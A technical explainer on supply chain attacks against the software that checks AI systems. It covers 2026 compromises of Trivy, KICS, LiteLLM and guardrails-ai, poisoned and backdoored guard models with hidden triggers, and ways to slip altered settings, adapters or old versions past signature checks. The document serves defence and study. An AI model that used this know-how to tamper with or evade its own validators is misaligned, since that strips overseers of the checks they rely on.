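# Supply chain attacks on the components that check AI systems: signatures, dependency audits and the detection of compromised validators

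## What validators do and how an attacker can reach them

In a software supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with a program before it reaches customers, by altering the source code, the machine that builds the program or the file that customers download. Customers then install the altered version themselves, usually as a routine update. The method works on any software, including the software that checks AI systems. An attacker who compromises that software controls a safeguard that still answers requests and writes logs as before.

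A validator is any component whose verdict determines whether an AI system's input, output or action is allowed, flagged or recorded. A validator is compromised if an adversary controls all or part of it, even if none of its verdicts has changed yet.

### Kinds of validator

A guard model, such as those in Meta's Llama Guard series, is trained to classify text as acceptable or not. A rule library does a similar job with ordinary code that applies hand-written rules, such as "reject any output that contains a card number". The Python package guardrails-ai is one example.

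Other programs query a policy server to check whether an action is allowed, such as an AI agent using a particular tool on a particular record. Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar are common policy engines. A gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, forwards an application's calls to model providers and can run checks on the way. Security scanners such as Trivy work earlier, in the release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds, signs and publishes new versions of software. They search the code and its packages for known problems and can stop a release.

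Validators are products with their own suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), treats every input or output filter as a separate link in the chain, with its own dependencies and update schedule. Putting the checks in one place makes them easier to manage but also makes that place more valuable to an attacker. Tallam (2026) proposes a design with a single decision point for everything an agent does in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, and concedes that whoever controls that point controls every decision.

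### A running example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads incoming mail, finds the matching order and proposes a payment. The proposal is a tool call, a structured request to another program, in this case the company's banking interface.

The call goes first to a gateway, which sends it to two checks. A rule library applies written rules, checking that the amount is under the limit and that the account number matches the supplier's file. A guard model, which the company downloaded from a public model hub, reads the invoice and the proposed payment and classifies the pair as acceptable or suspicious. If both checks pass, the gateway forwards the call. The company packages all of this in its own release pipeline, where a scanner inspects each build.

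| Part | What its verdict settles | Where the company gets it | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Whether a call goes through, and what the log records | Container image from a public registry | Every prompt and response; the keys for every model provider |
| Rule library | Whether a call fits the written rules | Python package from the public registry PyPI | Whatever the gateway can read, since it runs inside the same process |
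| Guard model | Whether a text looks acceptable | Weights from a model hub | The text it classifies |
| Scanner | Whether a new build may ship | Third-party tool that the pipeline downloads | Source code and the credentials on the build machine |

A rule library does not need the gateway's keys, but malicious code in the library can read them because Python does not isolate packages running in the same process.

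### Digests, signatures, dependencies and backdoors

A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, which people write as 64 characters, whether the file holds two lines of rules or twenty gigabytes of weights. Any change to the file changes the digest. Since there are more possible files than digests, some files must share one, and the method is safe only as long as nobody can find such a pair. People can find such pairs for the older function SHA-1. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software builds. The v1.0 text of its *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker who prepares a benign and a malicious file with the same SHA-1 digest, gets the benign one through review and then submits the malicious one.

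A matching digest helps only if the user knows the right digest, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest printed next to it. Public-key signatures address this problem. The publisher signs the file's digest with a private key and distributes the matching public key. The user recomputes the digest from the download and uses the public key to check it against the signature. Nobody can make a signature that passes this check without the private key.

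A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is harmless. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published a version that contained credential-stealing malware.

A dependency is software that a component needs to run, including the software that its other dependencies need. The company in the example chose one rule library. That library may need a text parser, the parser may need a character-encoding package, and the company has probably never heard of the people who maintain either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that a typical agent framework depends on dozens of Python packages, and lists model checkpoints, prompt templates and training datasets as other routes for an attacker.

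A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to an input or circumstance the attacker chose, called the trigger. In ordinary code, a backdoor might be one line that approves any payment to a certain account, and a careful reader could find that line. In a guard model, the same behaviour is spread over millions of numbers rather than written in a line someone could read.

### Where an attacker can enter

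Every part of the example passes through the same stages before it checks an invoice. The current draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* labels the entry points A to I, starting with a dishonest producer and ending with careless use. Many of its cases apply directly to validators.

**Source repository.** An attacker who controls two accounts can propose a malicious change to the code from one and approve it from the other. An attacker who can move a tag, the label other projects use for a version, can point "release 1.2" at a malicious revision, which everyone who requests that release then receives. For a guard model, the training data and training recipe play the role of source code, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour with mislabelled examples, without changing the code.

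**Build.** Build systems save time by caching compiled code. In one attack described by SLSA, the attacker compiles a file containing an authorisation check, using an option that replaces the check with the constant "true", and leaves the result in the cache. A later legitimate build uses that result, so the program customers run no longer performs the check, although reviewers still see it in the published source. The scanner also runs at this stage, alongside the publishing credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced a March compromise to the Trivy scanner in the project's pipeline.

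**Registry or model hub.** An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can upload a finished package without going through the source or the build. SLSA calls this the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out. A malicious version of guardrails-ai reached PyPI this way in May 2026, according to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-45758* (2026). On a model hub, the attacker may not need to steal anything. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) names a popular-looking fine-tune (a retrained copy of a known model) as the natural channel for a backdoor in the weights.

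**Installation.** The company may download the wrong package, such as one whose name differs by one letter from the intended one, or a public package that shares its name with an internal one. Some packages also run code during installation, before anyone has started the program. Models come with additional files that can carry an attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists loading scripts that execute code, tokenizers (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model) that change how a dangerous string is split, and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model's behaviour without changing its base weights). A company that checks only the digest of the base weights will therefore get a match even if the adapter is malicious.

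**Running process.** An attacker who controls the machine can swap the weights on disk, edit the rules or point the gateway at a different guard model. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) assumes this kind of attacker, either an insider at a cloud provider or an intruder who breaks out of a neighbouring container.

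Each dependency adds to the list because it has its own repository, build and registry entry. SLSA's draft covers dependencies recursively if they are present at build time, but leaves out those that a program loads only when it runs. This is a considerable gap for a gateway with many plug-in checks. Attackers can also target the verification tools, which compare a package with recorded expectations, such as the address of the official repository. The older SLSA text describes an attacker who edits that record so that it also accepts the attacker's own repository.

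### What the attacker wants

An attacker who controls a validator can steal the secrets it can read, block legitimate work, or let chosen actions pass. These aims correspond to the traditional security categories of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Laws and colleagues carried out concrete attacks on SAGA, a governance system in which a central policy server registers agents and decides which may contact which, and found all three open to an attacker.

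An attacker who compromises a validator can steal credentials without changing any of its verdicts. A gateway is an attractive target because it handles the keys for every model provider it connects to, as NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out. Keys can leak from a validator even without an attack. In March 2026 LiteLLM found a bug in its guardrail logging that could copy users' API keys in plain text into logs and traces. Malicious releases have targeted credentials too, including one of the guardrails-ai package, which stole them and used them to spread to other packages, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database. Stolen keys keep working after the validator is replaced, until somebody revokes them. Theft does leave traces, because the malicious code has to be somewhere in the package and the secrets have to leave over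 the network.

The other two aims depend on the validator making errors. A false positive is a harmless item that the validator flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it flags. A false negative is a harmful item that the validator lets through, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful items that it lets through.

An attacker who wants to block work makes the validator produce false positives. In the example, the guard model might reject every invoice from one supplier, perhaps a competitor of whoever paid for the attack. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in experiments that poisoned training data could make Llama Guard 4 reject a chosen class of harmless requests, or miss harmful ones that carried a chosen feature. They add that a narrower target makes discovery less likely. A company that gets too many false alarms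 may also lower the guard model's sensitivity, which would let more harmful requests through without the need for a backdoor. However, a blocked supplier is likely to ask about its unpaid invoices, which could expose the attack.

When a compromised validator approves an action the attacker chose, nobody reports the false negative, because the approval looks like thousands of others in the log and only the attacker knows it was wrong. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, trains classifiers to fail this way. They learn to label harmful prompts "safe" if they contain a trigger and "unsafe" if they don't, and to label harmless prompts "safe" in either case. A tester who does not know the trigger has no particular reason to try it.

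A backdoor in the invoice agent's guard model can be hard to detect from its error rate, as some invented figures show. Suppose the guard model receives 500 fraudulent invoices in a year and misses 2% of them, which is 10. A backdoored copy misses the same 10, plus 3 more that the attacker has marked with a trigger, an odd reference number. Its actual false negative rate is 13 out of 503, or about 2.6%. The company cannot observe that rate, because it would have to know about every fraud it missed. It can measure the rate on its own test set, but no invoice there carries the trigger, so both copies miss 2% if the attacker has trained the backdoored one well.

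How easily an investigator can detect a compromise depends partly on the kind of validator. A policy server that applies fixed rules should always give the same answer to the same request, so an investigator can rerun old requests through a clean copy and look for disagreements. Tallam relies on this to expose a compromised decision point, provided that the attacker cannot also rewrite the log. If a guard model arrived with a backdoor, the company has no clean copy, and rerunning the request repeats the wrong answer. Scanning the file does not help much either. *Model-as-a-Trojan* explains that model scanners and safer file formats deal with code that runs when a model loads, and a backdoor in the weights involves no such code.

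### Four questions for a defence

Defences against compromised validators check different things. Digests and signatures check whether a file is the one the supplier published. Provenance, a signed record of the source, builder and workflow behind a file, shows how it was made. Dependency audits and the inspection of model weights are attempts to find out what the validator contains. Testing and monitoring check how the validator behaves once it is running, which for the company in the example means whether it still stops the payments it should stop.

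## Documented compromises of scanners, gateways and guardrail software

In 2026 attackers compromised the scanners Trivy and KICS, the gateway LiteLLM and the rule library guardrails-ai. These products fill three of the four roles in the invoice example. Investigators link the March to May attacks to one group, TeamPCP, which steals credentials from one project and uses them to break into the next.

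### Trivy

Aqua Security maintains Trivy as an open-source project. Many companies run it through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automating builds. They add a line to their pipeline that names the Trivy action (a ready-made step) and a version tag.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attack began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and obtained a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers used their remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of the main Trivy action to malicious code. They also redirected all seven tags of a companion action that installs Trivy, and published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

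Companies that had used the same version of the action for years received the malicious code on their next run without changing anything. The attackers had copied the author names, dates and descriptions of the original revisions onto their own. However, the replacements were unsigned, although GitHub had signed the originals, and revisions supposedly from 2021 descended from one dated March 2026. Someone examining the history could have noticed these discrepancies, but pipelines that requested a tag ran the new code without warning.

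The tampered Trivy action was a 204-line script. Roughly the first half searched the build machine for secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. The second half was Trivy's ordinary scanning code, so after the theft the scan printed its usual results and the job appeared to succeed. The malicious version of the scanner program ran the real Trivy alongside the malware. A company that judged Trivy only by its scan results would have found nothing wrong.

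The malware looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, among many other things. On developers' own machines, the malicious scanner also installed a small program that regularly checked for further code to run. By 22 March the attackers were making such code available to it.

The Trivy team identified the attack at about 20:38 UTC, roughly three hours after it began. Aqua Security dates the containment to that time, but it lists longer exposure windows, about 3 hours 20 minutes for the malicious scanner and almost 12 hours for the main action, which was available until 05:40 the next morning. The attackers regained access and, on 22 March, published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public registry for container images, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

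One tag of the main action was not compromised, and Aqua gives two different reasons. In one place it credits GitHub's immutable releases, a feature meant to prevent changes to a published version. Elsewhere it says the tag already pointed to the revision on which the attackers based their own, so moving it would have drawn attention. Aqua advises against relying on immutable releases, because GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the poisoned versions.

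### Checkmarx KICS

The next target was the GitHub action for KICS, a free scanner from the security software company Checkmarx that checks the configuration files describing a company's cloud systems. *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that all 35 of the action's tags pointed to malware between 12:58 and 16:50 UTC on 23 March. The malware again took SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets from the build machine. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together) with enough permissions, it also tried to install a backdoor on every machine there. A user reported the attack publicly on GitHub, and the repository went offline shortly afterwards. Wiz attributed the attack to the same group with high confidence, partly because the malware encrypted the stolen data with the same public key.

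The scanner vendor Checkmarx (2026) believes that the attackers got in with credentials they had obtained through Trivy, another company's scanner. It dates their first access to its own GitHub repositories to 19 March, the day of the Trivy attack.

Reports differ on the extent of the attack on Checkmarx. The attack also hit a second action, in which researchers first saw only one malicious tag. Three days later, Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reported that the attackers had compromised all 91 tags. In a statement of 2 April, Checkmarx listed one version, plus any reference that led to the malicious code. The attackers also published two malicious extensions for code editors, at 02:53 UTC on 23 March according to Checkmarx and at 12:53 according to Wiz. A customer who relies on the wrong time could miss ten hours of installations or check machines that were never at risk.

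On 22 April the attackers returned with a malicious KICS container image. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) describes how the image scanned files as usual and sent a copy of the results to a server the attackers controlled. Configuration scans often find passwords and details of internal networks, so the attackers could get valuable information just by copying the results.

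Docker, which runs Docker Hub, caught the image within about half an hour. Its monitoring flagged a new image for review, and the reviewers found no matching release in the KICS source. The image also came from a repository created the day before. Docker reported that the attackers had overwritten five existing tags, including v2.1.20. Checkmarx maintains that the malicious files "did not override previously published, known safe versions". Both statements can be true if Checkmarx means versions identified by digest. The old image was still available under its digest, but anyone who pulled v2.1.20 by name during those minutes received the malicious one.

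The attackers used the stolen access to copy data from Checkmarx's repositories on 30 March, and a criminal group published the data on 25 April. A malicious Checkmarx plug-in for the build system Jenkins appeared on 9 May and stayed available for about 31 hours. Checkmarx believes the attackers used access from the March incident to publish it.

### LiteLLM

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, with no matching releases in the project's GitHub repository. In 1.82.7 the malware was in the gateway's server code and ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 followed within minutes, and once it was installed, its malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. Both versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, where gateways commonly keep their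 keys for model providers.

The company FutureSearch discovered the malware because of a bug in it. A plug-in running in the code editor Cursor had brought in LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware launched a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked that without this bug the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer (InfoQ, 2026), which is plausible, though the extra delay might have been a matter of hours. The malware in the Trivy and KICS actions had no such bug, and people noticed it within about three and four hours, respectively. One researcher was also watching the attackers' Telegram channel, where they had announced another large attack that morning.

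A user posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, and the attackers tried to suppress it. About an hour later, they closed the post using the hijacked account of LiteLLM's chief executive, according to *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, an investigation by the build-pipeline specialist Boost Security. Of the 334 comments on the post, 293 were generic phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!", which buried the useful ones. Most of the 123 accounts that posted these phrases were at least two years old and many appeared to belong to real developers, so the attackers had probably hijacked them. Users may therefore miss warnings on a project's own page if an attacker controls the project's accounts.

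#### How long the packages were live

Published accounts of the exposure differ by a factor of about four.

| Account | Upload | Quarantine | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 10:39 UTC | About 11:19 UTC | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI's LiteLLM incident report | No clock time given | No clock time given | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Wiz | About 08:30 UTC | 11:25 UTC | Just under 3 hours |

PyPI's duration is the most credible, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and its figure fits better with other evidence. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000, including those that request an older version. PyPI also received its first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the upload took place at 10:39, that report arrived at 11:58, ten minutes after the public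 warning on GitHub, and the quarantine began at about 13:11. On LiteLLM's timeline, PyPI would have quarantined the package almost half an hour before the GitHub warning.

*Security Townhall Updates*, a later account by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, repeats the figure of 40 minutes and adds that the packages were gone from PyPI by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded it between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. Because Wiz gives an earlier start time, a cautious company would check for installations and upgrades from 08:30 onward.

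#### The route from Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attackers got the project's publishing credentials through the Trivy scanner in its release pipeline. PyPI's report on the LiteLLM attack states this as fact. Boost Security agrees that Trivy is the likely source but could not find the step that connects the two attacks.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy in a security-testing job with access to more than 230 secrets, including the credentials for publishing on PyPI. However, the job took Trivy from a package source that was still serving the clean version, 0.69.3. Boost Security sampled the logs of runs between 19 and 24 March and found the clean version in all of them. LiteLLM did not use the tampered Trivy action either. The investigators also ruled out the package manager Homebrew, because it builds Trivy from source code that the attackers had not changed.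 The remaining possible sources are the program file on GitHub and the container image, which a developer or another job might have downloaded, but no public log shows this.

A LiteLLM maintainer named Trivy as the origin, but Boost Security points out that the maintainer cited a public web page based partly on Boost's own research, so the statement adds no independent evidence. LiteLLM's pipeline runs on CircleCI, whose *Reminder* reported no sign of a break-in at CircleCI itself. The case for Trivy is based on the timing, the attacker common to both incidents, and LiteLLM's use of the scanner. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but it would be risky to base a detailed lesson about pipelines on it.

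#### How many organisations were affected

There is no reliable count of the victims. *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack*, a page by the security vendor Minimus, gives an estimate of at least 1,000 business cloud environments affected by the Trivy incident. The 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM are not a count of victims, because an automated pipeline may download a package every time it runs, and one company can account for hundreds of downloads. A download also does not prove that the malware found anything worth stealing. Docker's records showed only a small number of users for the April KICS image. LiteLLM reported that customers running its official container image were not affected, because that image uses fixed versions of its dependencies.

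### guardrails-ai and the Guardrails Hub

The malicious version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai appeared on PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026. It belonged to the same campaign as an attack on the TanStack web libraries, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026).

The attackers had stolen a GitHub access token from an employee of Guardrails AI, the company behind the library. They used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories, which exposed the credentials for publishing on PyPI. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* describes these steps, citing the maintainers' advisory. Gurucul also compared the malicious version with the previous one and found that the only change was about 15 added lines in one file. When a program on a Linux machine loaded the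 library, those lines downloaded a second program from the attackers' server and ran it.

Security researchers identified the package within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. According to NVD, the maintainers found no requests from the malicious version to their own infrastructure, and no evidence in their logs that user data had left through their systems. These findings do not rule out theft from customers' machines, because the malware contacted a server belonging to the attackers and stolen credentials would not have passed through Guardrails AI's systems. The maintainers seem to have recognised this, since they told affected users to replace every credential on the machine and announced that they would invalidate all API keys for the Guardrails Hub on 13 May, according to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026).

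GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* contains another malware entry for the library. This entry refers to 19 May and describes charting software and a hijacked account on npm, the JavaScript package registry, neither of which fits a Python library for checking AI output. The entry was probably misfiled, and the evidence supports only one malicious release.

The Guardrails Hub is a catalogue from which users of the library install ready-made checks, such as one that looks for personal data. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail*, versions of guardrails-ai up to 0.6.7 installed these checks by downloading a description file from the Hub and running whatever script the file named, without verifying it. Anyone able to publish a check on the Hub could therefore run code on the machine of every user who installed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) appeared on 12 May, the day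 after the malicious release, but the two are unrelated. Neither entry reports an attack that used the flaw.

According to the GitLab list, an older flaw in versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10 meant that a malicious XML file could make the library run code as soon as a user loaded the file. A company like the one in the invoice example would therefore have had to trust everyone who wrote its checks and rule files, as well as the library's developers.

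### Two patient attacks: xz-utils and postmark-mcp

The attackers in these cases acted quickly and lost their access to users within hours, or in a little over a day for the Jenkins plug-in. Two earlier attacks, neither on software that checks AI systems, show what more patient attackers can do.

Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz-utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux distributions, contained a backdoor when they were released in February and March 2024. Someone using the name Jia Tan had begun contributing useful improvements in 2021 and gradually won the trust of the maintainer, who gave them the right to publish releases. On some Linux systems, the xz-utils compression library is loaded by the SSH server, which decides who may log in remotely. The backdoor interfered with that decision so that anyone who held the attacker's private key could run commands on the machine.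 It didn't affect other users' logins.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils in late March 2024 while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then version 5.6.0 had been public for almost five weeks, though it had mostly reached test and frequently updated editions of Linux. Ordinary logins still worked correctly, so a test that checked only their results would have missed the backdoor. A more carefully written backdoor might not have caused the delay.

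The second case, postmark-mcp, was an npm package that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.) The package had no connection with the company that runs Postmark. Its first fifteen versions worked as advertised. In September 2025 the author added a line to version 1.0.16 that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so users had no obvious reason to investigate. Koi Security, a security company, found and reported the change.

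A company that carefully inspected postmark-mcp before adopting it would have inspected a harmless version. The same applies to xz-utils before February 2024. Inspecting a validator at the time of purchase therefore provides little protection against a supplier who turns hostile later or who planned the attack from the beginning. The company would have to inspect each update too.

### Whether any payload changed a verdict

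The malware in the Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM and guardrails-ai incidents stole credentials, and some of it also spread to other projects or installed tools for later use. The credential-stealing LiteLLM release of October 2026 also loaded tools for running code remotely, according to LiteLLM (2026). None of the incident reports describes malware that changed what the validator approved or rejected, and none of the incidents involved the weights of a guard model. The clearest disruption in March was the crash at FutureSearch, which the attackers had not intended.

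The evidence about the published files is fairly good. Aqua's analysts separated the theft code in the Trivy action from the genuine scanning code, line by line. Gurucul's comparison shows that the malicious guardrails-ai release left the library's checking code unchanged. There is less evidence about what happened afterwards on infected machines. The lines added to guardrails-ai fetched a program from the attackers' server, and the attackers could replace that program at any time without publishing a new version of the package. A program running with the library's permissions could have changed the rules on a particular machine, and comparing the published packages would not reveal the change.

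Suppliers often cannot determine which customers a compromise affected. In its April statement, Checkmarx explained that the malicious code ran on customers' machines, whose logs it cannot see, so only the customers could check. It also warned that scanning a customer's code with Checkmarx's own products would not reveal the compromise, because the malware had run on the build machine and left no flaw in the code.

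The lack of reports of subtler backdoors is only limited evidence that none exist, because people discovered these attacks by noticing a crash, an image without a matching source release, or a change to a public repository. A backdoor that approved one kind of marked invoice would not need to search for passwords or contact an outside server. If it arrived in an ordinary release from a trusted maintainer, as the xz-utils backdoor did, there would be no missing source release to notice either. If five such backdoors existed and investigators had a one in ten chance of finding each, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that they found none would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

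There is also reason to think such attacks are rare. Almost any criminal can use or sell stolen credentials, and one malicious release can collect them from thousands of companies. A false approval is useful only to someone trying to get a particular payment or program past a particular company's check. Credential thieves also benefit from leaving the verdicts unchanged, because normal results delay discovery.

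That explanation concerns what attackers wanted in 2026, but attackers with other aims would have had the same opportunities. In the xz-utils case, someone worked for more than two years to corrupt a single kind of decision. TeamPCP had the access to do something similar with Trivy. TeamPCP's script ran before the scan and controlled how the scan started, so it could have hidden a chosen finding from the results.

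## Signing models and packages, and verifying the signature

In March 2026, pipelines ran malicious Trivy revisions that were unsigned, because the pipelines did not check for signatures. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* points out that signing software does not make the supply chain safer if nobody verifies the signatures. Sigstore is an open-source signing service for packages, container images and models, run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

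A Python package usually arrives as a single file, so the publisher signs one digest and the user checks it. A guard model arrives as a folder containing weights, settings and a tokenizer. If the publisher signs each file separately, users could mix files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes. An attacker could do this deliberately, for example by pairing new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

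### From files to a signed manifest

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) uses one signature for the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its main parts. The publisher's tool computes a digest of each file and writes it next to the file's path in a list, the manifest. For a model with n files, the manifest is

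M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))}

where pᵢ is the path of a file, fᵢ is its content and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The tool puts the list into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same bytes, and signs it with the publisher's private key sk:

σ = Sign(sk, M)

The manifest, the signature σ and any certificate go into a separate signature file, which the publisher distributes with the model. The model's own files stay unchanged, so the method works for any model format.

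The recipient computes a new manifest M′ from the files on disk and accepts the model only if three conditions hold:

1. Verify(pk, M, σ) = true, where pk is the signer's public key
2. pk belongs to the expected signer
3. M′ = M

The third condition requires both the paths and the digests to match, so it fails if a file is missing, altered or added. In a Red Hat demonstration with one of IBM's Granite models, the tool reported a signature mismatch after the configuration file was deleted.

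*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking the signer's identity before checking the files. The company can then apply its own rules, such as a ban on models in the pickle format, which can run code when loaded. The paper also describes a root hash, a single digest of the whole manifest that serves as a short identifier for one exact version of the model.

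The timing of signing and verification affects which tampering a signature can reveal. Google (2025) recommends signing the model during training and verifying it on upload to a hub, on selection for an application and before any further training. If the publisher signs only at publication, an insider could alter the model beforehand and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI advises recipients to verify just before loading the model into memory, because someone could tamper with the copy on the recipient's disk. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A guard model trained on poisoned data would still get a valid signature. If the company compresses the weights to run them on cheaper hardware, the digests change and the supplier's signature no longer matches.

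### Stored keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign. The simplest option is a key pair that the publisher generates once and stores. Recipients then need a trustworthy way to get the public key. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a named organisation, so recipients can trust a few authorities instead of collecting a key from every supplier. The publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then no outsider has confirmed the name. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS tool, publishers can also keep the key in a hardware device that does the signing. A thief then cannot simply copy the key from a disk.

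All of these leave the publisher with a key to protect, often for years. Sigstore's "keyless" signing does use a key, but only briefly. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out the steps:

1. The publisher, who may be a person or an automated pipeline, logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token confirming the account.
2. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
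3. Fulcio checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to the account, and records the certificate in a public log.
4. The tool signs the manifest and sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which returns a signed timestamp.

The recipient checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that it names the expected account, and that the logs contain the entries. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. It has usually expired by the time the recipient checks it, but Rekor's timestamp shows that the publisher signed while it was valid.

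The publisher no longer has to guard a key, but everyone involved relies on Sigstore and the identity providers. An attacker who controlled Fulcio could obtain a certificate in anyone's name, and one who controlled an identity provider could do so for any account there. Sigstore can replace the keys of a compromised service through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates and keys securely. Changes at the top level need signatures from several people in different organisations who keep their keys offline (three out of five in Sigstore's example).

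### What the public log adds

Suppose a thief copies a supplier's stored key, signs a malicious guard model and sends it to one customer. The supplier may never find out, because the signature exists only on that customer's machine. If the customer's tool requires a log entry, the thief has to publish one, and the supplier can see it.

The log is useful because outsiders can detect if anyone changes or deletes an entry, and anyone can search for new entries, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains. It doesn't prevent anyone from signing malicious files. The Go programming language uses a similar log to record the digest of each module, so an attacker who moved a version label to different code, as in the Trivy attack, would produce a mismatch.

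The log needs two kinds of monitoring. First, someone has to check that its operator has not removed entries or shown different logs to different people. Anyone can check Rekor for removed entries, and Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* names Purdue University as one organisation that does. Second, the supplier has to look for signatures it did not intend to make. The company in the invoice example could see that its guard model's publisher had signed something at three in the morning, but only the publisher would know whether it had planned a release.

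Sigstore provides a program, rekor-monitor, that alerts publishers when their identity appears in the log. In December 2025 Trail of Bits was still preparing it for production use. A possible next step was a service that would let publishers subscribe to alerts through a web form instead of running the monitor themselves. A customer therefore cannot assume that a supplier who signs with Sigstore also watches the log, and should ask.

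Even a prompt alert arrives after the signature exists, so it comes too late for a pipeline that has already installed the package.

### Three attacks on a signed guard model

Suppose the guard model in the invoice example consists of four files: the weights, the tokenizer, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a settings file. The settings file contains the score, 0.5, at which the model labels an invoice suspicious. The publisher has signed a manifest of all four files.

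In the first attack, the attacker changes one byte in the settings file, which turns 0.5 into 0.9. The model now lets through every invoice that scores between the two values. In the second, the attacker leaves the four files alone and adds a fifth, an adapter that makes the model more lenient. Some loading programs apply an adapter automatically if they find one in the model's folder. In the third, the attacker replaces the whole folder, including the signature file, with last year's version. The publisher had released the current version because the old one missed a common type of forged invoice.

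| Check | One altered byte | Added adapter | Old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the manifest is valid | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signer is the expected publisher | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Listed files match their digests | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Folder contains no unlisted files | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Version is the one the company expects | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

The attacker could write the new digest into the manifest to hide the altered byte, but this would invalidate the manifest's signature. If the attacker then signed the new manifest with a different key, the signature would be valid, and only the check on the signer's identity would catch the change.

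Whether the tool detects the added adapter depends on how the company runs it. Version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore files that the manifest does not list, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. This option can be useful when the folder also holds local notes or temporary files. Publishers can also leave certain paths out of the signature. For its Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to ignore two paths belonging to the version-control system Git. Each exception lets an attacker add a file without causing verification to fail, so the loading program should never read from the ignored locations. A simple way to ensure this is to copy only the listed files into an empty folder and load the model from there.

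The old version passes every check in the OMS rule because the publisher signed exactly those files. The company needs another way to know which version it should have. If an employee approves each update, the company can record the root hash of the approved manifest and reject anything else. It then hardly needs the signature for later downloads. The signature is more useful when an update arrives and the company does not yet know its digest.

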